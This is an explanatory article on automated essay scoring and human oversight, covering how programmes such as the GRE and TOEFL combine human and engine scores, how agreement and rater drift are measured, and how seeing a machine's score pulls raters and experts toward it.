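# Do human overseers lose independent judgment when they routinely check machine scores?

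## How do essay-scoring programmes combine people and machines?

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to grade written answers on the same scale that human graders use. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) traces the idea to 1966, when Ellis Page reported a program whose scores looked just like a human grader's. In 1999 the GMAT, a test for business-school applicants, began to use e-rater, an engine built by Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that also runs the GRE and TOEFL tests. According to *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013), the GMAT was the first large testing programme to rely on an engine for consequential decisions. It kept a human rater on every essay, and programmes have since continued to adjust how they divide scoring between raters and engines.

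That history is relevant to the many organisations that have a person check what their AI produces. The check is useful only if that person keeps forming their own judgment. A reviewer who has slipped into confirming the machine's output adds delay and a false sense of safety. This is hard to detect in most workplaces because nobody records what the reviewer would have concluded alone.

Essay scoring has better records. Zhang counts more than 1.3 million GRE essays in 2012, and the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers about 9.7 million written answers from a single round of school tests. Programmes routinely get two scores for the same piece of work, so they can compare how often two people agree with how often a person and an engine agree. They record what happens when the scores differ, and some publish the figures. But Zhang noted that little research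 had been published on how raters reason, particularly under working conditions, so most of the evidence consists of scores.

### Training a rater and fitting an engine

A rater works from a rubric, a description of what an essay must do to earn each score. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) includes an invented five-point example, in which a 5 conveys its meaning clearly in a well-articulated response, a 3 has obvious flaws but shows competence, and a 1 shows fundamental deficiencies. Such phrases are open to interpretation, so experts pick sample essays, agree on a score for each, and use them to show trainees how the scores differ. To qualify, trainees must then reproduce the experts' scores on a test at a set level of accuracy. Some programmes repeat the test before every scoring session. Programmes commonly give anyone who fails a second attempt, and may retrain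 or drop those who fail again. Once live scoring starts, supervisors rescore some of each rater's work and may mix in essays that experts have already scored.

Scoring programmes aim to make raters interchangeable, so that a writer's result depends on the essay and not on who read it. Raters are independent in that each judges the essay for themselves, but they all apply a shared standard rather than a personal idea of good writing.

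The engine gets its standard from those same raters. According to ETS, one algorithm extracts measurable properties of the text, called features, and a second turns them into a score. Attali and Burstein explain the features of the 2006 version of e-rater one by one. For grammar, the software counts the errors it detects, adds one (so that error-free essays do not all come out at zero), divides by the number of words and takes a logarithm. For organisation, it compares the essay with a five-paragraph plan of an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion, and gives no extra credit for a fourth main point. Other features cover vocabulary, style and the length of the essay's parts, and none of the features requires the software to follow an argument.

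Developers turn features into a score by finding the weights that bring the engine's predictions closest to the scores people have already given a set of essays. ETS's invented programme does this with a regression that predicts the first human rating from ten features. Developers then test the engine on scored essays that they kept out of the fitting. In Texas, developers used 70 per cent of responses for fitting the models, 15 per cent for combining them and 15 per cent for evaluation.

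Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, describes how the technology moved from hand-built features to neural networks that learn their own features, and then to large language models that can score an essay with few or no scored examples. A prompted language model does not need a regression on human scores, but researchers still judge it by its agreement with them, as *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) does.

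An engine's score is therefore best read as a prediction of the score a trained rater would give. Zhang warns that an engine can inherit the biases of the raters whose scores it predicts. ETS points out that comparing raters with one another will not expose a mistake they all make, and an engine fitted to their scores is likely to reproduce that mistake.

The other consequence is that an engine can produce scores like a human's in a way no human would. Attali and Burstein observe that a system measuring only essay length would agree with raters almost as often as raters agree with each other. Such a shortcut stops working when the essays change. An early version of e-rater gave its highest score to a very long essay that consisted of several paragraphs repeated 37 times, while human raters gave it the lowest score possible. ETS fixed that fault but later found a similar one, in which e-rater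 scored AI-written essays higher than human raters did. The engine was trained on essays written by people, and in their writing polished language usually goes with stronger work overall. A human check is most useful on essays like these, provided the human has read them.

### Whose score counts

Suppose a programme tolerates a one-point gap between the human rater and the engine, and the rater gives an essay 2 while the engine gives it 4. The writer's result depends on which of three arrangements the programme uses.

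Under a check-score rule, the engine's score is never part of the final score. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, describe the version that the GRE then used. One person scored the essay, and software compared that score with e-rater's. If the two were close enough, the human score stood. Otherwise, a second person read the essay and the programme averaged the two human scores, with a further human reading if those differed by more than a point. If the second reader gives our essay a 3, the average with the first reader's 2 is 2.5, and the engine's 4 only triggers the extra reading. No rater needs to see the machine score, because the software makes the comparison after the rater has finished. However, a second reader who knows why the essay was sent on can tell that the first reader's score was far from the engine's.

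In the averaging arrangement, which ETS calls contributory scoring, the human and machine scores both count towards the result. The rater again doesn't need to see the engine's score. In ETS's hypothetical programme, a second human scores the essay if the first two scores differ by more than one point, and the result is the mean of all three, so our essay gets (2 + 4 + 3) ÷ 3 = 3. The result can differ from check scoring even when the gap is too small to require a second human. If the rater gives 3 and the engine gives 4, check scoring produces a 3 and an equal-weight average produces a 3.5. Zhang mentions other weights, including one-third human and two-thirds machine, which would produce about 3.7.

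ETS expects averaging to produce more reliable scores than checking does, and prefers it where the evidence for the engine is good. Where that evidence is less clear, check scores can still help catch some poor human ratings. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for moving the GRE from checking to averaging in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*. The drawback is that the engine's mistakes now directly affect results whenever they fall inside the threshold.

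In the remaining arrangement, the engine's score is final unless a rule sends the response to a person. The rule may pick responses at random or pick those the engine is likely to have scored wrongly. Our essay would get a 4 unless the rule selected it. In Texas in spring 2024, people scored about 28 per cent of responses without seeing the engine's score, and their scores became final.

Zhang wrote in 2013 that automated scoring engines were not mature enough to score high-stakes tests alone. TOEFL, the English test that many universities ask foreign applicants to take, has since come to rely more on its engine. ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) describes a process in which the engine and a person both evaluated every response, and a second person came in if they disagreed. Under the rules in ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026),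 the engine scores the writing and speaking answers, and human ratings are used to train it and provide oversight.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) proposes two ways to grade national school-leaving essays. In the first, one human and one machine rate each essay, and a human moderator reviews those where the two scores differ widely. In the second, a machine screens the essays first so that people can concentrate on the borderline and disputed ones.

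In a check-score programme, a person scores the essay first and the machine checks that score, whereas under routing the machine scores first and a person checks it. Routing is therefore much closer to how people review AI output elsewhere. Figures from a check-score programme can show how human and machine scores compare when people score first, but those figures alone can't show how starting from the machine's answer affects a person.

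### Measuring agreement

Programmes mostly summarise human and machine scores with three statistics. The table gives invented scores for ten essays on a six-point scale. Essay 9 is the one just discussed.

| Essay | Rater | Engine | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
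| 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.3 | 3.4 | | 0.7 |

Exact agreement is the percentage of essays on which the two scores match. Here it is six out of ten, or 60 per cent. The figure is easy to understand but hard to compare across tests, because it depends heavily on the number of score points and how the scores are spread across them. For example, two people who marked an item right or wrong by tossing coins would agree half the time.

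Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both chance and the size of the gaps. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) gives the usual formula:

κ = 1 − (Σ w·O) ÷ (Σ w·E)

O is how often each pair of scores occurs, E is how often it would occur by chance, and w is a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the two scores. For the ten essays, the observed part is the average squared gap, 0.7. The chance part is the average squared gap across all hundred pairings of a rater score with an engine score from the table, 2.46. QWK is 1 − 0.7 ÷ 2.46, or about 0.72. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance.

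Essay 9 accounts for four of the seven penalty points. If the engine had given it a 3, exact agreement would still be 60 per cent, but QWK would rise to 0.83. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* cites a convention that values above 0.70 are acceptable for live scoring and values above 0.80 are strong. Changing the score of one essay would therefore move this small sample from acceptable to strong.

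*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of earlier studies, prefers quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) to measures of association such as correlation, because these can be high when actual agreement is low. For example, an engine that always scored one point below the rater would correlate perfectly with the rater but never give the same score.

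The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether one scorer gives higher scores on average. It is the difference between the two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. In the table, the averages differ by 0.1 and the pooled standard deviation is about 1.1, so the SMD is roughly 0.09. The Texas programme flags an engine if the SMD between its scores and the final human scores exceeds 0.15 in either direction. It also flags an engine if its QWK with people is more than 0.10 below the QWK between two people.

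Agreement between two human raters is a lower bar for scoring engines than one might think. Uto calculated an average QWK of 0.75 between the two human raters on a widely used set of English essays, and only 0.50 on a set by English learners. Some engines agree with the average of the two raters more closely than the raters agree with each other. This does not mean that the engines read better than people, because averaging two scores cancels some of the noise in each and makes the average easier to match than either rater's score alone.

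### What independent judgment means

Uto's calculations start from a standard model in test theory, and the same model gives a usable definition of independence. Each score is the essay's true quality plus an error:

rater's score = T + e_R

engine's score = T + e_M

The errors are not small. ETS puts the standard error of a GRE writing score at 0.40 points, which includes day-to-day variation in the writer's performance as well as scoring error. A human check is independent when the rater's error, e_R, and the engine's error, e_M, are uncorrelated across essays. Learning that the engine had overrated an essay would then be no reason to expect that the rater had overrated it too.

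This correlation matters more than agreement because agreement can improve while the combined score becomes less accurate. Suppose both errors average zero and have the same variance, σ², and call the correlation between them r. The average squared gap between the two scores is 2σ²(1 − r), and the error variance of their mean is σ²(1 + r) ÷ 2. When r is zero, averaging the two scores halves the error variance. If r rises to 0.5, perhaps because the rater has begun to rely on the engine's score, the average squared gap falls by half and the agreement figures improve, but the error variance of the combined score rises from 0.5σ² to 0.75σ². In the table above, a rater who glanced at the engine's scores and shifted the scores for essays 4 and 5 to match would raise exact agreement from 60 to 80 per cent without having read anything more carefully.

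Engines take their standard from human raters, so they can also take on the raters' biases. If every rater in the pool slightly favours long essays, the engine probably will too, and both will overrate the same essays even if neither has access to the other's score. In Uto's model, T is the average score that the whole pool of raters would give, so T includes the shared bias and the errors can still count as uncorrelated. If T instead means the quality that the rubric is supposed to capture, the errors correlate from the start, and hiding the engine's score can't remove that correlation. The useful comparison is between raters who score blind and raters who have seen the engine's score, since any extra correlation in the second group is the effect of seeing it.

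A rater's independence is separate from their accuracy. A rater who marks every essay one point too low is always wrong, but the check is still independent because the error is unrelated to the engine's. A rater who copies an excellent engine will usually be accurate but will catch none of its mistakes.

Disagreement with the machine doesn't prove that a reviewer is judging independently either. A reviewer who subtracts a point from every machine score to look rigorous never agrees exactly with the engine, yet the reviewer's errors correlate perfectly with the engine's. Someone who reads each essay properly will often give the same score as a good engine, because both scores reflect the essay's quality. Agreement figures alone can't distinguish that rater from one who has stopped reading. To tell them apart, a programme needs either an outside estimate of T, such as a score agreed by experts,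 or a group of raters who scored the same essays blind.

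## How far do raters drift when no machine score is in view?

Comparing raters who see an engine's scores with raters who score blind can show how the machine affects human judgment, but blind raters' scoring also changes over days and years. Researchers call this rater drift. Suppose a reviewer starts checking machine scores in January and is noticeably more generous by June. The machine may have caused the change, or the reviewer might have become more generous without it. A programme can't tell which unless it knows how much raters ordinarily drift.

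Drift is hard to demonstrate because a fall in average scores during a week of marking could mean that the raters became stricter or that the later essays were weaker. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* describes a way to separate these explanations in clinical exams, where examiners watch one medical student after another. Some of the performances were on video, so the same performance could come early in one sequence and late in another. Examiners gave the videos 1.3 points less, or 6.2 per cent, when they came late, and because the recordings were identical, the examiners must have changed. The effect was small, about a third of a standard deviation, and a straight line fitted to all the exam's scores showed no significant trend.

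### Severity, accuracy and use of the scale

The Advanced Placement (AP) programme offers college-level exams to American high-school students. Only one reader rated each essay in the English literature exam, so there was no second score to compare with the reader's. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition Examination*, used benchmark essays, for which a panel of very experienced readers agreed on scores. The researchers handed out copies during live scoring so that they could compare all the readers on the same essays. They looked for changes in readers' severity, accuracy and use of the scale's categories.

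An invented example shows why a programme needs to look for all of these. A rater using a six-point scale used to give four benchmark essays the same scores as the experts, but now scores them in one of the ways below.

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Essay D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Rater has become more severe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Rater has become less accurate | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
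| Rater has retreated to the middle | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

A supervisor who watched only the rater's average would notice the change in severity and miss the other two. In real scoring, raters drift in different ways. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed ratings from the 2002 AP English literature exam and found that some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the scale.

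Drifting toward the middle of the scale threatens a rater's independence more than a uniform shift in severity or a rise in random mistakes, neither of which ties the rater's errors to the engine's. A rater who drifts this way overrates weak essays and underrates strong ones. An engine fitted by regression tends to do the same, because its predictions cluster around the average unless the developers spread them out again. The two sets of errors then become correlated even though the rater has never seen a machine score.

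### A model in which severity changes by the day

The usual tool for estimating severity is the many-facet Rasch model, which treats each score as the joint result of the quality of the work and the habits of the rater. To track drift, researchers give each rater a separate severity for each period. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, starts from a version that one can write like this:

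ln(P_k ÷ P_(k−1)) = 1.7 × (θ − β_rt − d_k)

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. θ is the quality of the writer's work, and d_k is how hard it is to get from score k−1 to score k. The constant 1.7 only sets the units. β_rt, the severity of rater r at time t, is the term that matters for drift. When it rises, each score becomes less likely relative to the one below it.

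Uto had ten raters score the same 134 essays by Japanese university students over four days, a quarter of the essays each day. Each rater got the essays in a different random order, so the later ones should not have been better or worse than the earlier ones. The table gives the estimated severities of three raters and the average for all ten, calculated from the published figures. Higher numbers mean stricter scoring.

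| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| Rater 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rater 9 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| Average of ten raters | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.31 |

Rater 9 is lenient throughout and hardly drifts. Rater 6 starts strict and becomes 0.46 more lenient by day 3. In the model, that multiplies the odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores by e^(1.7 × 0.46), or about 2.2. If Rater 6 was equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4 on day 1, they would choose the 4 over the 3 about 69 per cent of the time on day 3. Rater 4 becomes 0.58 stricter between day 2 and day 4. The ten raters' average strictness stays within a range of about 0.05 over the four days.

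If the programme had started showing Rater 6 scores from a generous engine after day 1, anyone reading that rater's record would have blamed the engine for the rising scores, although the rater was going to become more lenient anyway. One person's before-and-after record is therefore very weak evidence of a machine's effect. Comparing groups over the same days is much better. If the programme randomly assigned raters to score with or without seeing the engine's scores, and average severity fell by 0.20 among those who saw them and by 0.05 among those who didn't, a fair estimate of the effect of seeing the scores would be a 0.15 drop in severity.

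Each daily figure in the table is based on about 33 essays, so small changes mean little. To check that the model could detect real drift, Uto recruited five extra raters and told them to score in faulty ways. One was told to become stricter every day, and that rater's estimated severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32, about three times the size of Rater 6's change.

Uto's model assumes that a rater's severity each day lies near the previous day's value, whereas older models estimated each day independently. It also estimates how much each rater's severity tends to change from one day to the next. This spread was 0.37 for Rater 4 and 0.10 for Rater 9. The assumption makes the estimates steadier when raters share few essays, and it fits what is known about gradual drift. But it would also tend to smooth out a sudden change, such as one that might occur on the day raters first see an engine's scores.

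Uto's full model also gives each rater a personal set of steps, d_k, to describe how that rater uses the scale. One of the extra raters had instructions to score mainly with 2, 3 and 4, and the estimated steps showed the middle categories covering too wide a range. Because the steps stay the same for all four days, they can't show whether a rater's habit changed. To detect drift towards the middle, the model would need a new set of steps for each period, which would require much more data.

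### Individuals move more than the average does

Accuracy is simpler to estimate than severity if the programme has responses with known expert scores. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) uses data from a testing programme that covered about 1.7 million American students in spring 2017. Expert-scored responses made up 5 per cent of what raters read and were mixed in with the ordinary ones, unmarked. In total, 1,329 raters gave them 644,670 scores. These responses were short pieces of writing scored from 0 to 2, and the analysis left out full essays.

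The measure was the distance between the rater's score and the expert's, whichever was higher. Leaving out the terms for teams, items and responses, the model for the distance y after t days of scoring is:

y = (b₀ + u_r) + (b₁ + v_r) × t + error

All raters share the starting level b₀ and the daily trend b₁, and u_r and v_r let rater r differ from the others in both. The shared starting level was 0.163, equivalent to about 16 one-point errors per hundred scores. The shared trend was less than 0.001 a day in either direction, so the raters as a group got neither better nor worse. But individual raters did change. Adding time to the model, with a separate trend for each rater, improved a standard measure of fit by about 2,000, where a difference of five counts as substantial.

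The average score can stay flat while individual raters drift, because their changes can cancel out. If half the raters become stricter by 0.3 and the other half more lenient by 0.3, the average does not change, but two equally good writers can now get different scores depending on who reads their work. This explains much of the apparent conflict between studies of drift. Researchers often find very little drift in the pool as a whole, but usually find some raters who have drifted when they follow individuals.

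A scoring programme can't rely on experienced raters to stay consistent. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, examined severity drift, experience and the pull towards the middle of the scale among people scoring an English essay. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* reports that they found similar overall accuracy, and similar changes in accuracy over time, among novices, experienced raters and team leaders, but that individual raters varied significantly from one time to another. Experience also made no detectable difference in the 2017 programme, where the most senior group had worked on nine or more scoring projects.

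Leckie and Baird suggested that this movement may come from particular raters reacting to particular responses, so some of it probably isn't drift in any useful sense. For example, a rater who finds sarcasm hard to score will look less accurate on a day with three sarcastic essays. The 2017 data are compatible with that explanation, since 71 per cent of the variation in accuracy remained unexplained. Lasting differences between raters accounted for only 3 per cent, and differences between responses for 22 per cent.

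The average also stayed steady in a programme that monitored its raters closely. Raters had to match the experts on at least 70 per cent of a qualifying set. Two raters independently scored 15 per cent of the responses, and team leaders used the results to decide whose work to reread. The 2022 analysis gives these controls as the likely reason why raters and teams differed so little, so there is little reason to expect the same stability from people whose work nobody rescores.

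Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters on a Californian school exam in five successive periods and found that the raters drifted towards the mean. During the scoring, the researchers gave feedback on severity to the "table leaders" who supervised the raters, and the leaders interpreted it and passed it on. The researchers planned to compare this with a control condition, but the comparison failed, and they believed that contamination among the table leaders was to blame. It is therefore unclear whether the feedback caused the convergence or whether it would have happened anyway. Noise may also have contributed, since a rater who looks extreme in one period partly by chance will usually look less extreme in the next.

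When strict and lenient raters all move towards the average, they will agree more often with a scoring engine, even if they have never seen its scores, because the engine predicts roughly what the average rater would give. Rising agreement between raters and a machine could therefore occur either because the raters have begun to defer to it or because they have become more like each other.

### First days, gaps and years

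How much drift researchers find also depends on when they measure it. Casabianca and colleagues found that drift was large among raters of classroom teaching in the first days of observation. Scoring a lesson differs from scoring an essay, but newly trained raters in any such job are still learning to apply the rubric to real cases. If an organisation introduces a machine and a new team of reviewers in the same week, it will be especially hard to tell whether early changes in the reviewers' scoring come from the machine or from their inexperience.

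In live scoring, GRE raters were also less accurate after longer gaps between scoring days, as Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) report in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* Their models also included the time raters spent on each response and the number of days in a row they had scored. They discuss the result in terms of how people retain knowledge and skills, and forgetting the details of a rubric is a plausible explanation. GRE raters take calibration tests partly to counter such changes, as Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) explain in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*. A reviewer who misses more of a machine's errors after a month away may simply be out of practice.

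The best evidence on drift over several years comes from Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*. They compared raters' scores with expert scores on seeded responses across three rounds, from 2016 to 2018, of a testing programme used by several US states. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly more severe on some traits of the writing and moderately more lenient on others.

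*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Measurement Incorporated, 2019) reports that the cumulative effect of this drift on students' results was less than one scaled-score point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. The three researchers worked for Measurement Incorporated, which scores tests for a living and has an interest in stable results, but their method is sound. The effect is small partly because hand-scored writing is only part of the test and partly because drift in opposite directions cancels. Since this is the net effect, an individual student whose essay went to an unusually strict rater could have lost more.

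### Using an engine to watch the raters

Expert-scored responses take a lot of work, because experts have to agree on the scores and somebody has to replace the responses as raters start to recognise them. A scoring engine seems to be an easier substitute. It scores every response, and a conventional engine gives the same text the same score over time unless somebody changes the software. If raters' scores move relative to the engine's, the raters may have drifted.

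In *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, an ETS study of the GRE, Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014) asked whether changes in the gap between human and e-rater scores were a plausible way to monitor human raters. They compared the scores by agreement, correlation and average difference, and concluded that tracking the discrepancies over time helps keep the meaning of the writing scores consistent. In *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, Wang and von Davier (2014) proposed methods for monitoring both human and automated scoring. They were more cautious about automated scoring, noting that much was still unknown about how such systems perform.

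That caution is justified. With each score written as the essay's quality plus an error, the quality cancels when one subtracts the engine's average from the raters' average, which leaves:

average gap = average human error − average engine error

A change in the gap between rater and engine scores can come from either the raters or the engine. Suppose both average 3.6 in the first year, and in the second year the raters still average 3.6 while the engine averages 3.8. Two explanations fit these figures equally well. The essays may have improved by 0.2 while the raters became stricter by 0.2. Or the essays may be no better but longer and more polished, so that the engine now overrates them and the raters' standards haven't changed. The second is a realistic possibility, given that e-rater scored AI-written essays higher than human raters did. A frozen engine always gives the same text the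 same score, but its average error still depends on what people write. If a programme updates its engine, the standard against which it compares raters changes too.

The method works better for comparing raters with one another. If the programme assigns essays at random, all raters face the same mix each week, so a change in the writing should affect everyone's gap in about the same way. A rater whose gap widens while the others' gaps stay the same has very probably drifted. When all the gaps shift together, either the raters or the writing may have changed.

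None of this works once the raters can see the engine's scores, because copying would also keep the gap small and stable.

### Rescoring old essays

A programme can check whether its whole pool of raters has drifted by having current raters rescore a sample of responses from an earlier round and comparing the new scores with the old ones. Testing specialists call this trend scoring. Because the responses are the same, changes in how people write can't explain a difference in scores.

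But it can come from how the programme chose the sample. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example, adapted here. Answers to a question can score only 1 or 2, and scoring is so unreliable that today's raters give half the papers a 1 and half a 2, whatever score the papers first received. The programme rescores a hundred papers.

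| Papers chosen, by first score | Old average | New average | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a 1, 50 with a 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No drift |
| 10 with a 1, 90 with a 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Raters have become stricter |
| 80 with a 1, 20 with a 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Raters have become more lenient |

The raters behave identically in every row, yet the differences in the lower two rows would easily be significant on an ordinary test. Real scoring is far more reliable than this, but it has a milder version of the same problem. The first rater will have overrated some of the papers given a top score, so those with top scores will on average score lower on a fresh reading. Programmes often sample equal numbers of papers from each score category to get enough of the rare scores, and this puts more of these papers in the sample. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan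 and Hess) and *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) had already shown that the usual tests and kappa statistics can be wrong in either direction for this reason.

Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy is to compare today's scores with those a second reader would have given at the time. Suppose that in the earlier round, second readers gave an average of 3.7 to papers that first received a 4. If today's raters also give those papers an average of 3.7, scoring has not changed, even though 3.7 is below 4. The analyst makes this comparison separately for each original score and then combines the results, giving more weight to the more common scores.

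The new comparisons for detecting rater drift were tested on simulated scores, with 1,000 runs for each of 78,750 combinations of conditions. The ordinary paired test raised far too many false alarms unless the rescored papers had the same spread of scores as the original round. The new comparisons raised false alarms about 2 per cent of the time, however the papers were chosen, and the best version detected real changes in 79 per cent of cases on average. Real raters may be messier than simulated ones, and the method needs second readings from the earlier round, which not every programme has.

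Donoghue and Sgammato point out that the same issues arise when comparing human scores with an engine's. If a programme sends raters only the responses that an engine scored highest, the raters will tend to score them lower than the engine did, even when neither the engine nor the raters are biased. A manager could easily mistake the lower scores for healthy scepticism.

Even a correct analysis of drift measures only how scoring has changed. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* notes that measures of drift support decisions about scores relative to past scores, whereas other models try to measure raters' inaccuracy directly. If the original raters were too generous, correcting today's scores to match theirs makes today's scores too generous as well.

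A programme that has begun to show raters an engine's scores could also have its current raters rescore essays that people scored before the change, with the engine's scores hidden. A shift in the scores would mean that the raters' own standards had moved since then, and a control group that had never worked with the engine would show how much of the shift was ordinary drift. If there was no shift, the raters could still be deferring to the engine's scores whenever they could see them.

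## What happens when raters can see the machine's score?

Under a check-score or averaging rule, raters don't need to see the engine's score, so the evidence on what they do when they can see it comes mostly from experiments. The most direct is *Scoring with the computer* (Attali, Lewis and Steier, 2013), in which experienced raters scored GRE essays under several conditions. Some of the essays took a position on an issue, and others critiqued somebody else's argument. When raters could see the automated scores, their own scores became more reliable and closer to the automated ones.

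The researchers wanted human scores that would add something to the engine's. Engines were weak at judging content and other higher-order aspects of writing, so a useful rater would concentrate on those. Showing raters the engine's score made them more reliable, but it worked against this aim by making their scores less distinct from the engine's. A finer scoring scale also raised reliability, and grouping essays of similar length had no effect on scores. A rubric that focused on higher-order skills raised reliability on one task and lowered it on the other.

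Scores can become more reliable without becoming more accurate. Attali and colleagues measured reliability partly by agreement between raters and partly by the consistency of each writer's scores across the two tasks. Two raters who both lean towards the machine's score will agree more often, whether or not that score is right. Consistency across tasks can rise for a similar reason. If an engine overrates long essays, it will probably overrate a wordy writer on both tasks, and raters who lean towards its scores will tend to do the same.

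### A simple model of anchoring

The pull of a visible score on a rater is a case of anchoring, and one can write it as a weighted average:

reported score = (1 − w) × own score + w × machine score

The rater's own score is the one they would have given blind. When w is 0, the machine's score has no influence, and when w is 1, the rater copies it. A blind rater gives the essay from earlier a 2, and the engine gives it a 4. If w is 0.25, the reported score is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5.

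Most scales don't allow half points, so w is best understood as an average over many scores. An average of 2.5 could come from raters who split evenly between 2 and 3, in which case every rater still reports some disagreement with the engine. It could also come from three raters in four ignoring the engine and one in four copying it, which would make a quarter of the checks worthless.

The model reproduces the GRE result. Suppose essay quality has a variance of 1, and each rater and the engine have an error variance of 0.5. When raters score blind, all the errors are independent. Now suppose two raters score the same essays while looking at the engine's scores.

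| | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two raters' scores | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between a rater's scores and the engine's | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlation between a rater's errors and the engine's | 0 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

A programme can calculate the top two rows from its ordinary records, and both would look like good news. The loss of independence appears only in the bottom row, which the programme can't calculate from those records.

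### Experts who saw the engine's weights

A similar pull appeared among experts deciding how an engine should score essays. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is the US government's survey of what schoolchildren know and can do. Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005), in *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, asked ten writing experts how much e-rater should count each of five aspects of NAEP essays, with weights adding up to 100. The experts were teachers, state education officials and academics, working in two committees of five.

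Both committees first set weights knowing only the names of the aspects. They then learned which features the software measured under each name and revised their weights. Only one committee also saw the weights e-rater was using. The table gives the average weights for one of the two essay questions.

| Aspect | e-rater | Informed committee, before → after | Uninformed committee, before → after |
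|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 43 | 13 → 25 | 16 → 23 |
| Organisation and development | 14 | 37 → 24 | 36 → 29 |
| Topical analysis | 6 | 28 → 19 | 35 → 40 |
| Word complexity | 8 | 11 → 13 | 9 → 6 |
| Essay length | 30 | 11 → 19 | 4 → 2 |

The informed committee's average distance from e-rater's weights fell from 20 points to 12 on this question and from 17 to 10 on the other. The uninformed committee moved only one point closer on each. The gap between the committees grew from 3 or 4 points to 10.

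Both the informed and uninformed committees raised the weight for grammar and cut the weight for organisation, so those changes probably had causes other than seeing e-rater's weights. Learning about the features may explain much of them. The changes for topical analysis (how closely an essay's vocabulary matches that of other essays on the question) and essay length are better evidence of e-rater's influence, because the committees moved in opposite directions and only the informed one moved towards e-rater's weights. Regression had produced most of those weights, but the informed committee also moved towards the 30 for essay length, which was a default that e-rater's developers had chosen.

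If we treat the committee as a single rater, the falls from 20 to 12 and from 17 to 10 each correspond to a w of about 0.4. I would not rely on these figures, and the study describes its own evidence on this point as "far from conclusive".

Each condition had only one committee, and the researchers balanced the committees by job and gender instead of assigning people at random. The members of each committee also discussed their weights together, so one persuasive member could have swayed the whole committee.

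In the journal version of the study, *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett used each committee's weights to score about a thousand pupils' answers to both questions. Scores from the informed committee's weights correlated better with human ratings, at 0.66 and 0.73 on the two questions, against 0.59 and 0.68 for the uninformed committee's. But they also correlated much more strongly with essay length, at 0.87 on both questions, against 0.73 and 0.76 for the uninformed committee's weights and 0.57 and 0.66 for human ratings. Seeing e-rater's weights had therefore helped the experts predict human ratings, but it had also moved them toward relying on essay length, which experts had given little weight when they decided for themselves.

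Bennett and Ben-Simon nonetheless suggested that future committees might start from the statistical weights and adjust them only somewhat. That is reasonable for predicting human scores, but it is a poor way to find out what experts independently think good writing is.

### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

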